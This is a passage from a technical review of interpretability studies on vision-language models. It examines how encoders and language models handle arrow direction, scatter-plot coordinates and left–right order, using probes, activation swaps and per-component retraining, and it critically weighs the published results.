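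The researcher should also run the probes on the encoder's input, where the patches have not yet exchanged any information, to measure how much of the computation the probes do themselves. A two-patch probe with a hidden layer might succeed even there, by recognising the letter and the arrowhead and combining them. A one-patch probe should fail there, so if it succeeds at the encoder's output, the encoder must have combined the two facts. The probes would need tens of thousands of drawings, which are easy to generate, so that a failure is unlikely to be due to a lack of training data.

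The probes still wouldn't show what the model does with the information. A swap could, using two drawings with the same answer:

| | Left node | Right node | Arrowhead | The arrow runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing 1 | A | B | right | from A to B |
| Drawing 2 | B | A | left | from A to B |
| Drawing 1 with the nodes from drawing 2 | B | A | right | from B to A |

Tartaglini and colleagues have already swapped encoder vectors in this way, copying the vectors at the positions of dots in one image into the same positions in another. Here the researcher would copy only the encoder's output vectors for the patches that show the two nodes, then ask the model which way the arrow runs.

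If the letters and the arrowhead are still separate facts at that stage, the language model should combine the new letters with the old arrowhead and answer "from B to A", which is wrong for both drawings. If the encoder has already combined them, the answer should stay the same, because the copied and remaining patches all come from drawings in which the arrow runs from A to B. In that case, the one-patch probes would show whether the combined signal is linear.

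General damage from the swap could also change the answer. As a control, the researcher could copy the node patches from a third drawing that differs from drawing 1 only in node colour. This swap should leave the answer about direction unchanged.

In Qwen3-VL, the researcher would have to swap patches in the whole groups of four that the adapter merges, at all four encoder depths that feed the language model. The released 8-billion-parameter version scores close to chance on direction, which leaves hardly any correct answers to change. The version that Guo and colleagues trained to list the connections in diagrams would be better to test, although that training may have changed where the model combines the letters with the arrowhead.

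## Scatter plots: correct coordinates in the encoder, wrong coordinates in the answer

A dot in a scatter plot is easier to study than an arrow because its position depends on one object, while an arrow involves two named ends and an arrowhead. Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford University found that linear probes could read the position of every dot from the vision encoders of three open models, even though the models' answers often contained the wrong coordinates. They concluded that the main fault lies in the handover from the encoder to the language model. Their experiments show convincingly that the encoders represent where the dots are, but provide weaker evidence that the handover is the main fault.

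### Five kinds of question about up to 16 dots

The FUGU test (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding) has 3,968 questions about 768 generated scatter plots. Each plot has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points at whole-number coordinates, on axes that run from 0 to 8. Each point has a different combination of shape and colour from the others in its plot, so a question can refer to "the red square". Each question asks the model to count the points, give the coordinates of one, calculate the distance between two, name the point with the largest or smallest x- or y-value, or give the mean position of all the points.

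Tartaglini and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 11B, which uses cross-attention, and LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, which place image tokens in the language model's input. InternVL3 also encodes four enlarged crops of the image. InternVL3 answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7%, and Llama 3.2 55.0%. Accuracy fell as the plots contained more points. On counting questions, all three models went from 100% accuracy with one point to 0% with 16.

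The study also gives scores for each kind of question, in percent, including two of the best commercial models of 2025:

| Model | Count | Position | Distance | Extreme point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 63.5 | 63.9 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 43.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 65.8 | 41.9 | 33.8 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| InternVL3 14B | 63.9 | 91.5 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 69.6 | 19.7 |
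| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 | 99.6 | 100 | 96.4 | 81.6 |

The commercial models had almost no trouble with counts, positions and distances, so whatever limits the small open models on these questions doesn't limit all vision-language models.

The low scores for the mean may be due more to the question's ambiguous wording than to the models' ability. The question asks for the coordinate "closest to the centroid", which could mean either the nearest whole-number position or the nearest data point. In one published example, Llama 3.2 calculated a centroid of (4.25, 6.75), then looked for the nearest data point instead of the nearest whole-number position. GPT-5 read every position correctly, so it could probably average them too.

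### Swapping dots between plots

To find where the encoder stores the information the model needs, Tartaglini and colleagues used swapping interventions on pairs of plots that differed as little as possible, copying only the patches that contain the dots.

Swapping the dots' patches at the first encoder layer succeeded every time, in all three models and for all five kinds of question. This was bound to happen, because swapping those patches there amounts to swapping the images. At later layers, swapping the dots' patches succeeded less often, while swapping all the other patches had as much effect as before or more. The information had spread from the dots into the rest of the image. Cui and colleagues found a similar spread in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2-VL 2B and Qwen3-VL 8B.

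Swapping a whole layer succeeded more often than swapping either group of patches alone. Tartaglini and colleagues take this to mean that the answer depends on the two groups interacting. But the same result would occur if both groups held copies of the red square's position, because swapping only one would leave the language model with two conflicting positions.

In Llama 3.2, some of the decline also occurs because the language model receives vectors from six depths of the encoder, so a swap in a late layer leaves the vectors from earlier layers unchanged. This affects whole-layer swaps just as much, so they are the right baseline for that model.

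### Perfect probes in the encoder

Swaps reveal little about the models' errors, so Tartaglini and colleagues studied them by training linear probes to predict coordinates. They trained a separate probe for each of the 16 combinations of shape and colour at each layer, using 1,200 images for training and 400 for testing. The test images put the object at combinations of x and y that the probe had not seen, so it couldn't succeed by memorising 64 positions.

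In all three encoders, the probes identified the position correctly in 100% of the test images. In the language models, they did less well:

- In Llama 3.2, probe accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer and kept rising, but it never reached the encoder's level.
- In LLaVA-OneVision, it dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout.

InternVL3 also gives the most accurate positions in its answers and LLaVA-OneVision the least accurate, as we would expect if the answers depend on what the probes detect. But three models that differ in size, encoder and training are too few to establish a connection.

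In Llama 3.2, the contrast was even greater for the distance between two points. Probes on the encoder predicted it perfectly, while probes on the language model largely failed. Tartaglini and colleagues repeated their conclusion about the handover at a vision science conference in May 2026.

### How a misread coordinate spoils a calculation

Llama 3.2 usually answers a question about distance by writing down the coordinates of the two points and applying the standard formula. In one example, it placed a blue star at (1, 2) and a green triangle at (7, 4), then calculated

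√((7 − 1)² + (4 − 2)²) = √40 ≈ 6.32

and answered 6. The calculation is right but the answer is wrong. FUGU accepts the true distance rounded either up or down, so the true distance must be at most 5 or at least 7, and Llama 3.2 must have misread at least one coordinate. For instance, if the star was really at (3, 2), the distance would be √20 ≈ 4.47, and only 4 or 5 would count as correct.

Smaller errors don't always make the final answer wrong. With the star at (1, 3), the distance would be √37 ≈ 6.08, and 6 would have been accepted. Llama 3.2 also got credit for another answer in which it rounded √17, about 4.12, to 5. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that every step was correct. *Do You See Me* (2025) found the same on a different test, where 29.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct responses contained a visual error.

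Misplacing one of two points by r units changes the distance between them by at most r. Llama 3.2 sometimes answered 5 or 6 when the true distance was 1, so unless it miscalculated the distance, it had misplaced the points by a total of at least 4 units. It may have been reading the position of a different point.

Some models misread more coordinates as points were added. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked for the coordinates of every point in a plot, Llama 3.2 got 91% right on the simplest plots but 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 60% with two points to 20%. InternVL3 remained almost perfect, so misread coordinates can't explain why it never counted 16 points correctly.

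### Supplying the true coordinates

If misread coordinates cause the wrong answers, supplying the right ones should fix them. Let p be the share of questions for which a model reads the coordinates correctly, q its accuracy when it has done so, and r its accuracy when it has not. Then

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)r

Supplying the true coordinates should raise accuracy to q, a gain of (1 − p)(q − r). The gain is large only if the model often misreads coordinates and can use correct ones. For example, with invented values of p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and r = 0.2, accuracy would rise from 55% to 90%.

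Tartaglini and colleagues inserted a list of coordinates at the start of the model's reasoning. The true coordinates substantially raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, but the models' own lists helped much less or lowered it. InternVL3's accuracy changed little, as the formula predicts for a model that already reads coordinates well.

Some of this improvement is trivial. The list has one line for each point, so its length gives the count, and it contains the answer to every question about a position. Only the questions about distances, extreme points and means test whether the language model can reason from correct coordinates. Llama 3.2 did not improve on distances. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it struggles with squares and square roots. The prompt may have made this worse, because the published template restricts the model's response to the answer, so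 it can't write out the calculation.

The test also doesn't show why the coordinates were wrong. The improvement would be the same whether the encoder failed to capture them, the adapter distorted them, or the language model retrieved the wrong ones.

Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, used the same approach on physics and geometry problems. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, the smallest with 27 billion parameters, and replaced each diagram with a description written by a person. Average accuracy on Geometry3K, a set of school geometry problems, rose from 46.9% to 73.2%. On the three physics tests, the gains were 2.0 to 10.3 percentage points, and on a set of olympiad geometry problems accuracy barely rose (32.1% to 32.4%).

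When given the description, Gemini solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the diagram, while the open models solved 7% to 19% of theirs. Misreading the diagram was therefore rarely the only obstacle for the open models. The 61% may be somewhat too high, because a model can solve a problem on a second attempt by luck, and the measure ignores problems that it solved with the diagram but failed with the description.

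### When correct coordinates do harm

Supplying correct values is a fair test only if the model would have used such values anyway. Tartaglini and colleagues found a clear case where this condition isn't met, using a second set of plots with 16 to 128 points and questions about the overall pattern. The model has to judge whether the correlation is above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belongs to, what type of function fits the data, or which point is the outlier. None of the three models listed coordinates on these questions unless told to. Supplying the true coordinates lowered accuracy on all four tasks at every number of points.

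A long list of numbers is probably a worse format than a picture for this purpose. *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024) gave four commercial models the same data as either a plot or text. With the plot, all four were better at identifying types of function and comparing correlations, and GPT-4o's accuracy on functions was more than twice as high. In FUGU the models still had the plot, but the list may have led them to use a method that doesn't suit the task, especially if they were again told to give only the answer.

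### Training on the same kinds of question

Tartaglini and colleagues then trained all parts of the three models on up to 100,000 examples covering both sets of tasks. Overall accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% for Llama 3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision, and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. Because no model came close to 100%, Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that current model designs impose fundamental limits.

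The scores on the five basic tasks, again in percent, don't fit that explanation well:

| Model after training | Count | Position | Distance | Extreme point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.3 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 86.8 | 88.0 | 36.3 | 65.2 | 94.2 |
| InternVL3 14B | 100 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 93.3 |

Training raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on positions from 41.9% to 88.0% without any change to the model's design. If the problem was in passing positions from the encoder to the language model, training largely fixed it. Accuracy on distances hardly changed, although the model could now read positions and even average them. The remaining problem was probably calculation, since before training the model gave distances directly without listing any coordinates.

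All three models also reached 98% to 99% accuracy on their training examples, so their designs allowed them to fit the tasks. The lower test scores show that what they learned doesn't fully carry over to new plots. More varied training data might help. The near-perfect counts may come partly from a shortcut, because the test plots contain only five different numbers of points, and a model can tell 8 from 16 without counting.

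### Is the handover at fault?

The argument that errors arise in the handover from the encoder to the language model compares two sets of probes that had very different tasks. The probes in the encoder were perfect and those in the language model were weaker, but neither set's task matches what the language model has to do.

Each encoder probe reads all the patches at once, with separate weights for every patch. In Llama 3.2, that is 1,601 vectors of 1,280 numbers, or about two million numbers per image. Suppose each vector contains a number s(t) that is 1 if the red square is at patch t and 0 if it isn't. To find the x-coordinate, the probe for the red square can compute

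score(c) = sum of s(t) over all patches t in column c

for each of the eight columns and pick the highest. It will always be right, even if no patch contains any information about where it is on the page. The probe's own weights supply that.

The language model has to find the patch that matches the words "red square", work out where that patch lies, and convert this into the units on the axes, all with weights that must also work for other objects and positions. The probe skips these steps because it handles only one object, has different weights for each patch, and learns from labels that are already in axis units. Its success shows that the encoder preserves the red square's location, but not that it supplies coordinates a language model could simply look up.

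A fairer probe would use the same weights for every patch and read the coordinates from one patch at a time. Running the original probe on the encoder's input would also show how well the probe can recover the coordinates without the encoder.

In the language model, the probes used only the text tokens of the prompt, according to the study's appendix. This makes sense for Llama 3.2, which has no image tokens in its input sequence, but the appendix gives vector sizes only for that model. If Tartaglini and colleagues used the same method for LLaVA-OneVision, its sharp drop compares image positions in the encoder with text positions in the language model. The coordinates could then have passed through the adapter intact and remained in the image tokens, which the study would not have probed. Yoshida and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of arrows by probing image and text positions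 separately.

A real drop at the image tokens would not prove a loss either, because an adapter can rearrange information without discarding it. For each photograph in a set of bird photographs, Li and colleagues found the most similar ones before and after the adapter. The two sets of matches overlapped by about 40% in LLaVA and Idefics2 but only 8% in Qwen2.5-VL. After the adapter, the five closest matches included a bird of the same species less often in LLaVA (21.8% to 17.2%) and Idefics2 (30.8% to 25.3%). They did so more than twice as often in Qwen2.5-VL (11.7% to 26.4%), where the adapter had changed the matches the most.

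Li and colleagues also found signs that the adapter loses information. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the adapter's output. In LLaVA and Idefics2, answers about photographs tended to be worse when the patches relevant to the question were reconstructed poorly. The researchers note that poor reconstruction could also come from the network they trained.

The fault may also come later, when the model has to express a position in numbers. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked two models which of nine places an object occupied in each of 200 photographs. Only the description of the nine places changed. Guessing scores 11.1%:

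| How the nine places were described | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| In words, such as "top-left" | 68.5% | 68.0% |
| As coordinates from 0 to 999 | 59.5% | 5.0% |
| As pixel coordinates | 20.0% | 59.0% |

Each model did better with the type of coordinates it was trained on. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below chance on the 0-to-999 scale because it often treated the numbers as pixels. The models could give the position in words, so it had evidently reached the language model in both cases. When the question supplied pixel coordinates and asked which object was there, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 3.5 points lower than it did with words.

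FUGU's axes add another coordinate system, and a model could locate the red square correctly but convert its position to axis values wrongly. The questions about extreme points offer a rough check, because the answer is a shape and colour instead of a number. LLaVA-OneVision scored higher on these questions (66.3%) than on positions (41.9%), even though they use only plots with at least four points. This is what we would expect if it had trouble with the conversion. Llama 3.2 scored lower on extreme points (50.8%) than on positions (63.9%), so this explanation can't cover both models.

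Other studies also place much of the difficulty after the encoder, but they don't establish which later part is responsible. In *Why Vision Language Models Struggle with Visual Arithmetic?*, Huang, Qin and colleagues used probes on counting and comparing lengths. They found that encoders usually capture enough information, but that the language model often fails to decode it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* by keeping a CLIP encoder fixed and training the rest of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model on 250,000 chart examples. The model's average accuracy on chart questions rose from 25.9% to 53.2%, so the encoder's output had contained a lot of information that the model wasn't using. When they started with a CLIP encoder already trained on charts, the average rose to 56.0%, so the encoder mattered too.

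## Left, middle and right: spatial order supplied mainly by the encoder

Questions about which object is to the left of another are simpler than questions about arrows, because the answer depends only on where the objects are. Cui and colleagues traced how five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters answer such questions. In four of them, the language model gets the order of the objects mainly from the encoder's vectors, including those for the empty background. The fifth, Pixtral, seems to work out the order in its language model, and a separate study suggests that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 do something similar when they locate objects.

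### Three squares in a row

The simplest images show three coloured squares in a row or a column. The question names the middle one, for example "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Other sets use coloured shapes, pictures of everyday objects, or photographs combined so that each image shows three objects. On the three drawn sets, Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 4B answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly. Pixtral 12B answered only 55% to 63% correctly, not far above the 50% a model would score by ruling out the colour named in the question and guessing between the other two.

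To find out what the model knows just before it answers, Cui and colleagues ran their last-position swap on 100 pairs of images for each direction and setting (50 for Pixtral). In their example, the answer is red (leftmost) for the first image and black (rightmost) for the second, and the rightmost square in the first image is blue. Copying the second run's state into the first gave these results in Qwen2-VL 7B:

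| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the copied state carries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | red | nothing that changes the answer |
| 20 to 22 | blue | the object's place in the row |
| 23 to 27 | black | the colour itself |

The same three stages appear in the other four models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) had already found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL 7B first works out an object's position and then retrieves its features, but had not established where the position information comes from.

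The copied state might instead carry only the request, "to the right of the middle square", which would also lead to the answer "blue" in the first image. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. Its images show a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and Qwen3-VL 8B has to give the letter inside a named shape. The panels differ between the two images, so copying the request and copying the location lead to different letters. For swaps at layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter at the copied location. It gave the letter that matched the copied request in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer.

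### Reading the order from the encoder

Cui and colleagues then trained linear probes on the image tokens, taken directly after the adapter, to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. With 90 training images, the probes were nearly perfect on 30 new ones. Although the probes had been trained only on squares, their predictions for the background formed vertical strips. For example, they also classified patches above and below the left square as "left".

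The strips alone are weak evidence that the background encodes the order of the objects. In Gemma's encoder, they exist before the first layer, when no patch has received information from any other. This encoder adds a learned location vector to each patch, so a probe can recognise the left side of the page without detecting a square. Qwen2-VL's encoder has no such vectors and uses location only when computing attention. There, the probe starts at chance, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

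A further test separates order from location. Cui and colleagues drew the row in two places, so that the third square of one row was exactly where the first square of the other had been. A probe that knows only the location can get the other four squares right, plus one of the two at the shared location, for an accuracy of

(4 + 1) / 6 ≈ 83%

Before the first layer of Gemma's encoder, the probe scored 81%. By layer 10 it scored 99%, so the vectors also reflected where a square was relative to the others. Location still mattered, however, since a probe trained on only one of the two rows failed on the other.

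### Why swapping the squares is not enough

To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues changed the order carried by the vectors without changing the colours. Suppose one image shows a row of red, green and blue squares, and a second shows the same row mirrored. The researchers replace the red square's vectors in the first image with the red square's vectors from the second, and do the same for the blue square. The left square is still red and the right square still blue, but their vectors now come from the opposite side of a picture. If the language model relies on the encoder's information about order, its answer to "left of green" should change from red to blue.

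Copying only the squares' vectors didn't reliably change the answer. Also copying the vectors for the surrounding strips did reliably change it, both at the language model's input and in its layers up to about layer 24 in Qwen2-VL 7B. The copied vectors replaced the old ones at the same positions in the input sequence, so the language model could have determined left and right from the sequence alone, but its answers followed the encoder's signal.

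The strip swap changes much more of the image than the square swap. Qwen2-VL represents the image as 12 by 12 tokens. The two squares occupy eight of these 144 tokens, while the two full-height strips, each four tokens wide, occupy 96. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the strip swap also works for horizontal rows in Gemma, where the two strips cover only three eighths of the image.

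Probes can read the order from the squares' own vectors, so the smaller swap may have failed because the unchanged background outweighed them. Swapping only the background would show whether it can determine the answer without the squares. The result might also explain why, in an experiment on household objects, Qwen2.5-VL could still state an object's relation to another after researchers had erased that object's image tokens.

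### When the encoder's signal is removed

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the language model can work out the order without the encoder's help. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image. For the background, they used vectors from an empty image. Accuracy before and after was:

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
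| Qwen2-VL 7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral 12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Cui and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 33% and conclude that the language model can partly compensate. But a model can score 50% by ruling out the object named in the question and guessing between the other two, and most of the remaining scores show little or no ability beyond that. The intervention may also exaggerate the models' dependence on the encoder, because it gives all three squares vectors from the middle of an image, which could actively mislead the language model instead of just removing the squares' positions.

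A second swap gives better evidence that the language model has a mechanism of its own. With the encoder's order removed, copying only the squares' hidden states in the middle layers (roughly 11 to 20 in Qwen2-VL 7B) changed the answer. The language model had evidently attached an order to the squares themselves. This order was almost entirely relative (first, second, third), whereas the encoder's signal mixes relative order with location on the page. The swap uses only examples that the impaired model still answers correctly, so some of these results are based on few images.

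### Models that depend less on the encoder

In Pixtral, swapping strips had no effect at the language model's input and worked only in layers 8 to 17, where the language model's own mechanism operates. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model constructs the order itself, which could also explain Pixtral's low accuracy. Gemma is a partial exception, because swapping the encoder's output didn't change the answer for squares in a column.

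In Qwen3-VL too, the encoder probably supplies the order, through extra features that the model adds in its first few layers. Swapping strips at the input had no effect in this model either, but the swap worked from layer 1 of the language model onwards, well before the language model's own mechanism, which operates in layers 12 to 23. For an object's colour, by contrast, Du and colleagues found that the model's answers mostly followed the features at the input.

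In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 rely on the language model to locate objects. They trained linear probes to predict each patch's position in the image. The probes worked in the encoder's early layers but largely failed by its last ones. Inside the language model, their accuracy started low and rose to a peak at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5 7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5 8B.

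Their interventions suggest that the language model rebuilds the layout from the order of the image tokens in its input. When they shuffled all the tokens, the models could still name the objects but could hardly draw boxes around them. LLaVA-1.5 7B's localisation score fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, and InternVL3.5's from 72.6% to 4.7%. When they copied an object's tokens into the positions around it, the predicted box grew to include the copies. If the models had relied on locations stored in the vectors, the copies would still have encoded the original location.

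The two studies asked different questions, which may account for some of the disagreement. A box requires exact edges, while "left of" requires only a rough position, which an encoder might keep even if it loses the exact one. The encoders also differ, so the Qwen2-VL result may not hold for every model that takes image tokens as input.

### Correcting errors on photographs

Cui and colleagues next tried to correct errors on COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options the second time, and counted an example as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%.

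They trained position probes on examples the model had answered correctly, then added the probes' directions to every image token before it entered the language model:

e′(t) = e(t) + α p

Here e(t) is the vector at image token t, p is a direction learned by the probe, and α is a strength between 1 and 15. This needs no information about where the objects are. The much-quoted result, that the method corrects up to 55% of errors, is the 54.5% for Qwen2-VL 2B in the second row:

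| Measure | Qwen2-VL 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Errors corrected, best strength for each example | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| The same, with random directions | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all examples | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy on all 440 examples at strength 6 | 70.9% | 53.6% |

The 55% is an upper bound, because the researchers tried several strengths on each error and counted it as corrected if any of them worked. In normal use, nobody would know which strength to choose. When they chose one strength using some of Qwen2-VL 2B's errors and tested it on the rest, it corrected 32% of left–right errors and 38% of above–below errors, against 16% and 19% for random directions. These tests used only 31 and 21 errors, respectively.

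The last row also counts answers that the change made wrong. Qwen2-VL 2B still gained 11 points, but Gemma gained less than one because the change made almost as many answers wrong as it corrected. Larger models had few wrong answers to correct. Qwen2-VL 7B already scored 96.1% on its test examples, and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 98.6%.

For a given direction and strength, Cui and colleagues' method adds the same vector to every token. This leaves the difference between a token on the left and one on the right unchanged, so the method doesn't quite amplify the encoder's signal, although they describe it that way. Its advantage over random directions shows that the answers are sensitive to the directions the probes found, but is weaker evidence that the errors occurred because the encoder's signal was too faint. A probe trained on left and right also corrected a third of the above–below errors in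 Qwen2-VL 2B, almost as many as a probe trained on above and below. The researchers attribute this to a shared code for "first" and "second", though a less specific effect on the language model could also explain it.

The same method slightly reduced accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. At strength 6, accuracy fell by 2.8 points for Qwen2-VL 2B and 5.0 points for Gemma.

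Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for the source of errors on the same kind of photograph. In both LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 11B, wrong answers tended to occur when the hidden states at the words for the objects carried the wrong positions, so the later layers were probably reasoning correctly from bad information. The researchers then blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph. Blurring the object mattered less, relative to blurring elsewhere, when LLaVA was wrong than when it was right. Llama showed no such difference. They tentatively attribute LLaVA's errors to the encoder and Llama's to the handover, and call these conclusions preliminary. LLaVA's result would look the same if the encoder had represented the object well but the language model had attended to the wrong patches.

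### Influential patches outside the target

Other studies have also found that models use patches outside the object in question. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this in CLIP. They corrupted an image with noise, restored the original hidden state at one patch in one layer, and measured how much of the lost image–text matching score returned:

Γ = (s_restored − s_corrupted) / (s_original − s_corrupted)

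Γ is 1 if restoring a patch recovers the whole score and 0 if restoring it has no effect. Over 100 samples, the correlation between a patch's Γ and its overlap with the target object was only 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

The measure of overlap makes some patches look less relevant than they are. It divides the area shared by the patch and the target's box by the total area they cover together, so a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. In the study's main example, a patch with a Γ of 0.718 has an overlap of 0.049 and could be entirely inside the target's box. But several other influential patches had no overlap, so the measure alone can't account for the finding.

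*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when LLaVA models named the main object in a photograph. The models used only some of the object's patches and a few from the background. According to *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), a few encoder tokens that receive unusually high attention carry a coarse summary of the whole image and strongly affect the model's output.

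These scattered patches differ from the strips, which cover whole columns and carry a position. The patches also don't matter for every task. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased the tokens with unusually large vectors, which researchers suspect of holding such summaries, scores for naming and locating objects changed by at most 1.4 points. Erasing the object's own tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's localisation score from 35.3% to 5.9%, while erasing the same number of random tokens hardly affected it.

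### From a row to an arrow

Qwen3-VL 8B answered every question about the rows of squares correctly, but did little better than chance at identifying the direction of an arrow in the drawings of Yoshida and colleagues. The model can evidently use the order of objects but not an arrow between them.

The order of two objects follows from their locations, and the encoder receives the position of every patch. But the locations of nodes A and B don't determine which way an arrow between them points. The encoder's position signal could help the model locate the nodes and the arrowhead, if the encoder registers something that small, but the model would still have to combine these positions to work out the arrow's direction.

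Longer arrows also require the model to follow a line, which a row of squares does not. Kumar S and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model from early 2026, puzzles in which it had to find the other end of a tangled string. It did better when each string had its own colour and made mistakes when they were all the same colour, even with only two strings. They suspect that the encoder breaks up the continuous line, but they have reported only a few examples, and the language model could equally be causing the mistakes.

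The two findings are more alike in where the information may be. Yoshida and colleagues found that background patches in graph drawings carry counts, and the strips show that they can carry positions too. Swapping only the patches of two nodes might therefore not change the answer, because the background still carries the old positions. Swaps in diagrams need to include the area around the nodes, but in a crowded diagram that area also contains other nodes and arrows.

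## Weakening or retraining one part at a time

Researchers also retrain one part of a model, or switch off some of its attention, and measure how the results change. Retraining the language model often improves the answers even when the encoder is unchanged, so the encoder's output must have contained information that the language model wasn't using. This doesn't prove that the language model was the source of the errors, because a language model can also compensate for a weak encoder.

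### The same encoder with and without a language model

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what an encoder can do alone with what a full model built on it can do. They used CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and two encoders trained on images without captions, one of them Meta's DINOv2. Other researchers had already connected each encoder to the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna by training only the adapter, so the encoder inside each full model was identical to the original.

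The tasks require careful looking but little knowledge. In three of them, the model must match a point in one picture to one of four points in another. The correct match is the same spot in a scene, the same part of a similar object, or a part with the same use, such as a handle. In the other tasks, the model must identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, or which picture shows a different object from the rest.

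For the matching tasks, the encoder needs no extra training. If r is its vector at the reference point and c(k) its vector at candidate k, the choice is the candidate with the highest cosine similarity:

k* = argmax r·c(k) / (‖r‖ ‖c(k)‖)

These are the scores for two of the four encoders:

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 alone | Full model with DINOv2 | CLIP alone | Full model with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
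| Same spot | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Same part | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| Same use | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
| Closer object | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Painting style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Different object | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% |

The full models hardly used the pictures. Replacing each picture with a blank image lowered accuracy by at most 10 points on any task. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when used alone, but the full model built on it was not the best on any of them.

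The comparison favours the encoders, however. Fu and colleagues located the marked points separately, then only had to compare the encoder's vectors at those coordinates. The full model had to find the points, read their letters and work out which comparison to make. DINOv2 learned from images alone and may represent letters poorly, which could explain why its advantage disappeared. For the question about distance from the camera, the researchers also trained an extra network on the encoder's output.

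The full models had another disadvantage, because they received all the pictures for a question stitched into one image. Stitching doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since three other models that accept separate pictures did little better at finding the different object: LLaVA-NeXT scored 34.0%, Phi-3 32.0% and Qwen-VL 43.0%.

### Looking for the loss after the encoder

Fu and colleagues checked whether the adapter or the language model destroys the visual information by repeating four of the direct comparisons on the image tokens after the adapter and after each language model layer. Accuracy mostly held up until the last layer, where it sometimes fell sharply. This is better evidence than a probe would give that the adapter preserves the visual information, because the comparisons use cosine similarity, which has no weights that could learn to undo a distortion.

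They also tested whether a better prompt would help, by training one, five or ten extra vectors to place before the question. The gains were small.

Finally, they retrained the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task. They used LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Each part had 16.7 million trainable weights. Training the language model generally raised accuracy the most, though the gains were smaller on the task of finding the different object.

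The study shows these gains only as bars, but it gives figures for a related problem, the models' preference for certain answers. If p(k) is the share of responses that choose option k, and q(k) is the share of questions for which k is correct, the mismatch is

TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

| Task | Before training | Encoder trained | Adapter trained | Language model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.121 |
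| Same part | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| Same use | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| Closer object | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| Painting style | 0.259 | 0.474 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| Different object | 0.386 | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.069 |

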